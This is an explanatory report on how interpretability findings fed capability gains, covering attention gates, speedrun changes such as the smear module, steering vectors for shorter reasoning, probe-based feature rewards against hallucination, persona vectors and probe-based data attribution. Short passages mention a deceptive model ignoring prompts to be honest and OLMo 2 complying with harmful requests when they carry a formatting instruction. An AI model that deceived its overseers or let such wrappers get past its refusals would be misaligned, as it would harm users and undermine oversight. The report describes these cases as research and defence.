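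The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba did publish comparisons, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 computed from the current token, which can bring the output close to zero when the head has nothing useful to add. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, and raised the score on the MMLU exam by about two points. The drop in perplexity is equivalent to training with about 1.7 times the compute at the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, or about 1.3 times at an exponent of 0.1. Qwen then used the gate in Qwen3-Next.

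The Qwen team found the gate by testing about 30 variants of attention, then partly explained its success by the reduction in sinks. StreamingLLM's designers, by contrast, saw the sink before they knew what to change.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 27. Entrants may change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of training tokens. If a change affects learning, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

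The contest began in May 2024 with a baseline by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes. By October 2025 entrants had cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The number of training tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). Entrants therefore made training about 14 times faster by using fewer tokens, and another 1.4 times faster by processing them more quickly.

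*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (Dial, 2025) describes the last stretch, when the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. It lists 16 changes, most of them Dial's own, with a rough estimate of the time each one saved. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, 19 from changes to the model and its training and 9 from faster code.

#### The smear module

Dial observed that several heads in a transformer commonly end up attending only to the previous token. An attention head is an expensive way to do this, since it scores every position in view and then picks the same neighbour each time. His smear module does the job once, before the first layer:

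$$\hat{x}_t = x_t + \lambda\,\sigma\!\left(w \cdot x_t^{(1:12)}\right) x_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$, and $x_t^{(1:12)}$ is its first 12 entries. The model learns the 12 weights in $w$ and the single number $\lambda$, and $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The module adds a fraction of the previous token's embedding to the current one, and the current token determines the fraction. After training, this fraction averaged 7%. In the phrase "Mr Patel", the first layer receives the embedding of "Patel" plus a small fraction of the embedding of "Mr".

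A separate change addresses attention sinks by multiplying each head's output by a gate, as in Qwen's design. To save time, it computes the gate from only 12 entries of the residual stream. Dial reports that the change greatly reduced attention to each document's first token.

The official record times give a check on his estimates for changes that had a record to themselves:

| Change | Dial's estimate | Official times | Official saving |
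|---|---|---|---|
| Smear module | 1.5 s | 153.9 to 152.8 s | 1.1 s |
| Attention gate | 0.5 s | 169.0 to 168.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Removal of the first feed-forward layer | 1.5 s | 163.9 to 163.0 s | 0.9 s |
| More accurate method for Muon's update | 1 s | 149.0 to 148.6 s | 0.4 s |

By the official times, the smear module made training 1.007 times as fast, and the gate made it 1.002 times as fast. If frontier training got the same relative savings, they would equal about a day and about seven hours of progress, respectively, at Ho's current best guess for the rate of progress. All the changes together cut the official time from 173.8 to 141.5 seconds, a gain of 1.23, equal to about a month of progress on the same assumption. These gains are in time rather than operations, so they include savings that compute-equivalent gain would not count.

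#### Other changes that began with inspection

One entrant switched off each feed-forward layer in turn, found that the first contributed least, and removed it. The model then needed slightly more training steps, but each step took less time. Dial studied how the model perfectly predicted a long, odd web address the second time it appeared. He learned what the last layer was doing, which led him to extend how far back some layers could attend after training.

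He also suspected that early layers had to both give later layers context and contribute to the final prediction, because their output stays in the residual stream. Output that is useful as context may not help the prediction. Following an idea from another entrant, Sebastian Müller, he let the model subtract the early layers' contributions just before predicting. It learned to subtract half of what the first two thirds of its layers had added. He estimates that this saved 2 seconds.

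### From 124 million parameters to large models

The speedrun's organisers concede that some of its methods probably won't work at scale. As evidence that others do, *Modded-NanoGPT* cites a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the October 2024 recipe. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233, while Karpathy's baseline cost $576. The gain was a factor of 2.5, compared with about 3.5 for the small model at the time. The measures differ, but much of the gain evidently remained at twelve times the size. The test came a year before the smear module and the gate, so it doesn't show whether those work at scale.

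The smear module's saving might shrink in a large model, because a large model may need only about as many previous-token heads as a small one, and they would then make up a much smaller share of its computation. The saving from Canon layers, which also mix neighbouring tokens, persisted at 8 billion parameters. But that result may not carry over to the smear module, because Canon layers mix tokens throughout the network, while the smear module does so only at the input of a model that entrants had already optimised heavily.

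The gate seems to help more at larger scale. It saved 0.2% in the speedrun, while Qwen's version was worth perhaps 30 to 70% more compute in a model over 100 times larger. The two gates differ in detail, but there are reasons to expect a larger benefit in long runs. Massive activations make training less stable and low-precision arithmetic less accurate, and a run of under three minutes leaves little time for either problem to matter. The speedrun's result also includes the time spent computing the gate, which matters relatively more in a small model.

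The changes have spread among small models too. *RECORD*, MarioPaerle's entry in an OpenAI contest, combined the smear module and the attention gate in a model of less than 16 megabytes. Muon is still the clearest case of a speedrun invention that developers use in very large models.

### How much work an observation takes

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the speedrun's most successful entrants about how long they worked on their records. The smear module took about 25 hours. About 20 of those were spent studying the validation text and the behaviour of attention heads, mostly pursuing ideas that failed, and 3 to 5 were spent on tuning. Writing the code took very little time.

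At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $3,750 of labour for a 0.7% gain, or about $5,400 per 1%. METR puts the recent average for the contest at 16 hours, or about $2,500, per 1%. So in this case, at least, inspecting the network was not an unusually cheap way to speed up training. These figures probably understate the effort, since one entrant also spent some 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Each entrant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck.

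Using somebody else's idea takes much less work than developing a new one. METR concluded, from an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, that a 1% speed-up takes about 2 hours with an imported technique and about eight times as long with an original one. The model's estimates matched the entrants' own only weakly, and they leave out the work of whoever developed the imported technique. Still, someone who publishes an observation about waste in networks evidently saves other developers most of the work of finding a speed-up.

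### AI agents and the record in 2026

In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March, when the time stood at 86 seconds. Imported ideas had made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and original ones 1.6 times. Original ideas became more common once entrants had caught up with published research. Four records were credited to an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but judged them similar to typical human records of the same period. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for attention windows, a bug people had missed for months.

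METR then ran six agents itself, starting from a March record of 85.6 seconds and giving each up to $10,000 and five days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up. At METR's rate, a 1.5% gain would cost about $3,750 in human labour, though METR thinks its set-up for the agents wasted money on experiments. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two newer models' ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

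Other agents have done better. In June, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. On that track, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents built heavily on methods people were publishing at the time. When the company required new ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

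By August the human record on that track was down to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on the track, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps and without internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. The models mostly found the same ingredients, all similar to published methods, but the best models tested more carefully and returned to ideas that had failed earlier. The rules fixed the architecture, so no agent could have invented something like the smear module.

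These agents were already good at tuning and combining known ideas, which is most of the work left after someone publishes an observation. They make it easier to turn an explanation into a speed-up, so they could increase the side effects of publishing one, even if they rarely produce explanations themselves.

The largest recent gain came from a different kind of idea, which was to give the model hints retrieved from n-grams, or runs of a few consecutive tokens. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how this method cut the record from 39.9 seconds, where it stood in October 2026, to 6.7. That is a speedup of 6.0 times, compared with about 5.4 times from all the other improvements since the start of 2025. Language models used n-gram statistics decades before anyone studied attention heads. Such hints probably help a small, briefly trained model much more than a large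 one, which learns common sequences anyway.

### Sinks and smearing on the four questions

Few of these people were working on safety. Xiao and colleagues wanted models to handle long streams of text, Qwen and OpenAI wanted better models, and speedrun entrants wanted a faster time. Dial is a partial exception. When a reader asked about his views on alignment, he said that he could best contribute by understanding AI systems deeply, and that capabilities work gave him the clearest feedback.

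The origins of the smear module and StreamingLLM are well documented. In each case, someone saw a specific pattern in a trained network and made a change to address it. Neither needed much from interpretability as a field, since anyone with access to a model can plot its attention weights. However, interpretability researchers also use Dial's term for the heads he replaced, "previous token head".

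The measured savings range from 0.2% for the speedrun's gate to a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.7 for Qwen's. Only the saving from Qwen's gate would matter much to a frontier developer, and that gate has the weakest link to any earlier explanation.

Other people would have made most of these changes soon. Qwen published its gate three months before Dial's entered the speedrun, Miller proposed a softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing two years before gpt-oss, and RWKV was blending neighbouring tokens in 2021. Dial expects the large laboratories to be well ahead of anything in his post. One reader replied that the field has enough little-explored topics for an amateur to find something new, but thought the speedrun unlikely to matter. Many engineers had commercial or competitive reasons to look for the same waste, so a safety team that kept such an observation to itself would probably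 have delayed its use by months at most.

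## Steering vectors as a way to improve performance

Steering works on a trained model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, whereas developers have to build short convolutions and attention gates into a model before training it. Safety researchers developed much of the technique to control what models do. Others have since used it to make models reason more briefly or more accurately.

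### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to some property of text, such as being friendly or being brief. The usual way to find one is to run the model on pairs of texts that differ in that property, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the text that has the property and $h_i^{-}$ the activation for its counterpart. While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector to the activation $h$ at that layer:

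$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the other way.

Suppose that a residual stream had only three entries and that a researcher wanted shorter reasoning. Two maths problems, each with a concise and a verbose solution, might give these activations:

| | Concise solution | Verbose solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 4, −2) |
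| Problem 2 | (3, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 4) | (2, 0, −2) |
| Average | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 2, −2) |

The steering vector is (1, 2, −2). If the model's activation on a new problem is (2, 0, 4) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, steering changes it to (2.5, 1, 3).

Suppose that this is the last layer and that the next token can only be "Wait", which often begins another check of the work, or "Therefore". The score for "Wait" is the third entry minus the second, and the score for "Therefore" is the sum of the first two. Steering changes these scores from 4 and 2 to 2 and 3.5, which lowers the probability of "Wait" from 88% to 18%. With $\alpha = 1$ the probability would be under 1%, and the model would almost never check its work, even when it should.

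### Activation addition and its relatives

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, a method that needs only one pair of prompts. The researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's activations as it completed the sentence "I hate you because". The steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

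In the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention. They trained probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, to find attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements. They then shifted those activations towards the ones typical of true statements. Andy Zou and colleagues followed with representation engineering, a wider set of such techniques that they presented as an approach to AI transparency. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of contrasting examples, and used the result to control behaviours such as making up facts.

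A forum post about the work, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization*, called activation addition an "alignment method". Turner and colleagues hoped that later versions could steer a model with something like a "be helpful" vector, and so advance safety without harming the model's abilities.

But they also stated from the start that they wanted to improve models' performance. Their paper opens by observing that language models have hidden capabilities that nobody knows how to bring out fully. They called this gap an "elicitation overhang" and proposed activation engineering as a way to reduce it, though they doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill.

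### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at length, and every extra token takes computation. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used steering to reduce that computation. For 50 maths problems, they had the model write its usual long solutions and OpenAI's GPT-4o write concise ones with little English. They calculated the average difference in activations between the long and concise solutions at the last token, and added the resulting vector at every step as the model wrote.

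They chose the strength by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of how far steering shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. If the token scores respond almost linearly to steering, their rule is

$$\alpha = \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the divergence they allow and $a$ is how far the scores move per unit of $\alpha$. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, so a vector with $a = 0.2$ would get a strength of about 0.32. In a test with a range of strengths, accuracy held up until roughly the value that the rule recommends, then dropped sharply.

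The table gives the average number of tokens per solution on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH500, 500 harder problems. The prompt was an instruction to keep each step of the draft to at most five words. Early stopping ends the reasoning once the model's confidence is high enough.

| Model | Test | Ordinary | Prompt for short drafts | Early stopping | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
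| 7 billion parameters | MATH500 | 3,984 | 1,852 | 2,143 | 1,543 |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 1,080 | 550 | 917 | 536 |
| 8 billion | MATH500 | 3,554 | 3,028 | 2,830 | 2,353 |
| 8 billion | GSM8K | 2,610 | 914 | 2,124 | 850 |
| 32 billion | MATH500 | 4,508 | 3,400 | 3,316 | 2,222 |
| 32 billion | GSM8K | 1,530 | 1,116 | 977 | 830 |

Steering gave the shortest solutions every time and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest reduction in length was 67%, for the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, but the prompt alone shortened the same solutions by 65%. Compared with the better of the two alternatives in each row, steering reduced the number of tokens by a factor of 1.03 to 1.5.

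Azizi and colleagues also report that steering made the 8-billion-parameter model 2.73 times as fast on MATH500. Its solutions there were 34% shorter, which would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. It is unclear what caused the rest of the speed-up.

The vector did capture something general about wordiness. The vectors from the two sets of problems pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 would mean the same direction). The GSM8K vector shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 solutions almost as much as the MATH500 vector did. However, both sets are maths problems, so this doesn't show that the vector would work for, say, legal arguments.

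This saving applies each time the model answers a question. It does not reduce training compute, so it has no compute-equivalent gain in the usual sense.

### Reasoning that base models can already do

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model either by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct solutions, or by distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used steering to find out what this training adds.

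The researchers first sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a few recurring features. They then trained one steering vector per kind to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models disagreed.

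Finally, they ran both models together. When the models agreed on the next token, the combined system wrote it. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step should come next, and the matching vector steered the base model towards it.

These are some of the results on MATH500, in percent of problems solved:

| Training of the reasoning model | Size | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
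|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | 8 billion | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Distillation | 32 billion | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their figures give that average only if a fifth model, trained with both methods, is included. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8%.

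Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. Two controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, and choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from 77% to between 20% and 28%. The low figures for distillation are harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, the method may have failed to find good vectors for those models.

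The vectors also depended partly on the reasoning model, since they were trained to reproduce its tokens. But for the models trained by reinforcement learning, the combined system used only a handful of vectors and steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens, so the vectors are unlikely to have supplied whole solutions.

This method reveals an ability without making it cheaper to use. The reasoning model has to run alongside the base model to determine when to steer, so the combined system costs more to run than the reasoning model alone. It also usually solves fewer problems, so a developer would gain nothing by deploying it. The finding could still save money indirectly if it led to a cheaper way of teaching a base model when to use each step. Venhoff and colleagues hope their work will inform "more efficient methods for eliciting reasoning from base models".

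### Trained vectors and full fine-tuning

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly to raise a model's score. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector to each layer and trained only these vectors by reinforcement learning on maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 8 billion. They compared this with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights alone. These are their scores on MATH500 after training on similar problems:

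| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

Steering performed almost as well as full fine-tuning, and in one case better. Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model already had the ability.

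The lowest starting scores exaggerate the gains, though. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer only if the model used a formatting command to put it in a box, which base models often don't do. In their experiment, steering raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.6% to 73.8%. Venhoff and colleagues, who used a different prompt and had another AI model grade the answers, measured 51.9% for the same base model. From that starting score, the gain would be about 22 percentage points instead of 73, and much of the other 51 points probably came from the model learning to finish and format its answer.

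In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised the model's average score on six maths tests from 14.3 to 29.4. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers put "To" at the end of the prompt instead of using the vector, they got about three quarters of the gain.

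With vectors in every layer, the same model averaged 42.9, compared with 43.8 for full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8 with vectors and 26.4 with full fine-tuning. Llama started at 11.7 when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, but at 21.5 when it always picked the most likely token. Most of its improvement therefore only made up for the harm from random sampling.

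Trained vectors save memory and storage, but probably not much computation. Each training step in the 2026 experiments still required 2,048 complete solutions, 16 for each of 128 problems. Reusing vectors on related models could save more computation. Vectors trained on a base model gave its instruction-following version 55% to 94% of the gain from training new ones. Transfers between other related models were less successful, and one made the model worse.

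### Prompts as the cheaper alternative

Anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it, and AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares the two approaches. The model must follow an instruction while working a given concept, such as apple trees, into its answer. Prompts and fine-tuning have consistently done better than steering on this task. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make the steered answer more likely than the original one. This narrowed the gap considerably on models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, but prompts still did better.

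In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders, whose features can serve as steering vectors, work better than AxBench's results suggested. When they selected and labelled the features better, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA. But these experiments measure control over what a text mentions, so they are only indirect evidence about whether steering improves performance in maths or coding.

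Alex Turner, who had led the work on activation addition, and Mark Kurzeja ran a more direct test at Google DeepMind by trying to make Gemini more truthful. They trained steering vectors on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Steering raised the score of an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by 4.

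The advantage disappeared with the next version of the model. Steering now reached 92.6%, but the long prompt reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The new version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so steering had less hidden ability to bring out. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result "largely negative". They also came to doubt whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all.

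This pattern may well repeat, because developers work hard to make models follow instructions. The pattern matters less for safety than for performance. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that a deceptive model might ignore a prompt asking it to be honest, whereas steering acts directly on its activations. This problem doesn't arise for someone who only wants better maths answers, since a model has no obvious reason to resist that request.

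The gains that hold up are often small. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) tested steering on four models that reason about spoken questions. Its three steering variants raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5% on average over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Side effects and use in deployed models

Steering can damage abilities it isn't meant to affect. Turner and colleagues found almost no effect on factual knowledge when they steered a model towards the topic of weddings, but steering for sentiment made the generated text less fluent by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. On the early Gemini 1.5 models, the truthfulness vectors lowered scores on the MMLU exam when the models reasoned step by step. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that a product would need conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the situation calls for it.

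Steering is also unreliable. The same vector can help on one prompt and have little effect, or even do harm, on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links this to the limits of treating a behaviour as a single straight direction.

No developer is known to use steering vectors to improve the performance of a deployed model, although researchers have used them during training, as with Anthropic's persona vectors. Google came fairly close when one of its teams strongly preferred steered answers to prompted ones on the first version of Gemini 1.5, but the team preferred prompted answers on the second version.

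The lack of public reports is weak evidence that developers don't use steering, because a vector of constant strength can be stored as bias terms in the weights, where no outsider would notice it. A better reason to doubt that steering matters much is that large developers can already change all the weights, and full fine-tuning and LoRA usually match or beat steering without needing anything extra while the model runs. Steering is more attractive to people who have an open model but lack the hardware or money to retrain it.

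### Steering on the four questions

Turner and colleagues wanted both to control models more safely and to make fuller use of their abilities, so only part of the later improvement in performance was unplanned. The researchers who used steering to improve performance had other aims. Azizi and colleagues wanted answers that took less compute. Sinii and colleagues, who work at the company T-Tech, wrote two papers to explain what reinforcement learning changes in a model. Venhoff and colleagues had the same aim and were supported by MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers.

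The later methods clearly build on the safety work. The compression method uses the same arithmetic as contrastive activation addition, and all of these papers cite Turner and colleagues. The trained vectors also derive from BitFit, a 2021 method unrelated to safety that fine-tunes only a model's bias terms.

The best-supported gain from steering is that models use less compute per answer because they reason more briefly. Steering shortened reasoning by a factor of 1.5 to 3.1 compared with doing nothing, but by at most 1.5 compared with the better alternative in each test, either a prompt for short drafts or early stopping. There is no measured saving in training. The effect could be far larger if the work on base models led to reinforcement learning that needed much less compute, but nobody has yet built such a method.

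Without the safety researchers, others would probably have developed steering within a year or so. Image researchers were adding "smile" vectors to generated faces in 2016, and other researchers extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, though they had to run a separate optimization for each vector. Work on shortening models' reasoning would hardly have been delayed, because several groups were already pursuing it through prompts, early stopping and retraining.

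## Interpretability signals used in training

Since 2025, researchers have used a model's internal signals to train it as well as to steer it after training, so its activations help determine what it learns.

### Feature rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. A short program can score a maths answer, but scoring a biography means looking up each claim, which is slow and expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, took the score from the model's activations instead. The aim was to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Earlier studies had found that activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model's text doesn't reflect it.

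The team used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions requiring long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma answered each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, picked out about 5 million claims and checked each one twice. It judged 65% correct and 23% false, and left the rest undecided. The team then had Gemma deal with the false claims. Gemini graded the attempts, and only 15% of Gemma's corrections succeeded.

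The team then trained four probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and another estimates the probability that a claim is false. The other two estimate the probability that a correction or a retraction has succeeded.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and the probes flag the claims that are probably false. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses, which may keep the claim, correct it or withdraw it. If $p$ is the probability of success according to the matching probe, the reward is roughly

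$$R_{\text{correction}} = p \qquad R_{\text{retraction}} = 0.65\,(p - \lambda)$$

The factor of 0.65 makes a good retraction, which is easier to write, worth less than a good correction. The penalty $\lambda$ rises while more than 40% of the responses are retractions, so the model can't do well by retracting every claim. If $p$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a correction earns 0.8 and a retraction earns 0.46. A response that keeps the claim earns nothing. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

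### How far hallucinations fell

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer on 999 test questions. The table shows how many remained in each set-up, after subtracting those the model corrected or withdrew and adding the true claims it wrongly changed.

| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Original model, with flagged claims corrected as it writes | 12.0 | 31% |
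| Model fine-tuned on the graded examples, with corrections | 10.6 | 39% |
| Model trained with feature rewards, on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Model trained with feature rewards, with corrections | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses to each flag | 7.4 | 58% |

Goodfire's headline 58% reduction in false claims is for a whole system, in which probes monitor the model and insert its corrections into the answer. The trained model on its own made only 10% fewer false claims. The largest part, 35 percentage points, came from the model making fewer false claims after seeing corrections in its own text. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the original model got about 25 points from the same effect without any reinforcement learning.

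Fine-tuning is the most informative baseline because it used the same graded examples but not the probes as a reward. Feature rewards beat it by almost 20 points, although the team tested only one fine-tuned model.

After training, the model almost never kept true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept more than a third of them. This was probably because keeping a claim earned no reward. In about 3% of answers, the inserted corrections disrupted the text. In one case, the model wrongly labeled a real court case as nonexistent, then kept retracting its own statements about it. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the results could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand.

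Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original model's, while MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests may have missed some damage, especially in mathematics, because the original model scored only 23.3% in the team's set-up on a maths benchmark where Google reports 83.8%.

### The cost of the reward

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064 for the same number of rewards, or 90 times as much.

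This comparison leaves out the labels that the probes learned from. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, so checking 5 million claims twice took about a million requests. Grading corrections and retractions took about 660,000 more. At the price the team assumed, $35 per thousand requests, the labels would have cost around $58,000. Including this cost reduces the advantage for a single training run to between five and six times, though a developer could reuse the probes in later runs.

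Gemma would be a cheaper judge than Gemini, but it was a poor one. The team had the original model write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's written grades. The probes' choices properly resolved 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for the choices based on Gemma's grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more. These results fit the idea that activations contain information that the model doesn't put into words. However, the probes had learned from Gemini's labels, which Gemma's grades didn't draw on, and this could explain part of the difference.

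### Persona vectors

Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Software can build one from a plain-language description of the trait, and developers can use the vector to find training examples that would strengthen the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes preventative training, in which developers apply the vector during fine-tuning to stop the model from learning the trait.

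During training, the developer steers the model towards the unwanted trait so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Suppose the training answers are full of flattery, and imitating them requires a shift of 5 units in the flattery direction. If the developer's vector supplies all 5, training doesn't need to change the weights in that direction, and the flattery disappears when the developer removes the vector after training. If the vector supplies only 3, training changes the weights to supply the other 2.

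*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested this method in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data in each experiment taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Training on bad advice about one subject can make a model harmful in general, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without this happening.

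The main alternative was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to show the unwanted trait. On average, neither method was better at both keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. Steering had a clearer advantage for traits that a prompt could not bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. It worked in two of three such experiments, while prompting was among the worst methods. Riché and colleagues' own method, which replaces the vector with a small trained add-on, did better on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

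So a persona vector often does little more than a well-chosen sentence in the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting that already works in practice. Riché and colleagues cite a report that it reduced one kind of broad misbehaviour by 75 to 90% in a company's production training. Both methods could also help capabilities indirectly, by letting developers use valuable training data that would otherwise make a model misbehave.

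### Choosing the training data

Developers can also use internal signals to decide which examples to train on. An older approach estimates each example's influence from gradients. One small training step on an example $z$ changes the loss on a target example $t$ by about

$$\Delta L(t) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(t) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

so $z$ helps if the two gradients point in similar directions. Influence functions refine this estimate by taking account of how the loss surface curves. They are expensive because every example needs its own gradient over a very large number of parameters.

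In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) replaced the target example with a direction in the activations that represents a concept, and showed that a simple probe approximates the resulting measure. The probes performed about as well as influence functions and were more than ten times as fast.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a test on a fault that arose naturally. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had learned this from preference data, pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the activations for the model's answers before and after this training, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between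 the two answers matched that direction.

Researchers removed the 30,000 training pairs that a probe ranked highest and retrained the model, which cut harmful answers by 63%. Ranking the pairs with gradients or with GPT-5-mini as a judge led to smaller reductions, though both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. Scores on maths and instruction-following tests did not fall. Twenty AI models had written the answers in the dataset, and the cruder step of leaving out the four models that the probe ranked worst cut harmful answers by 84%.

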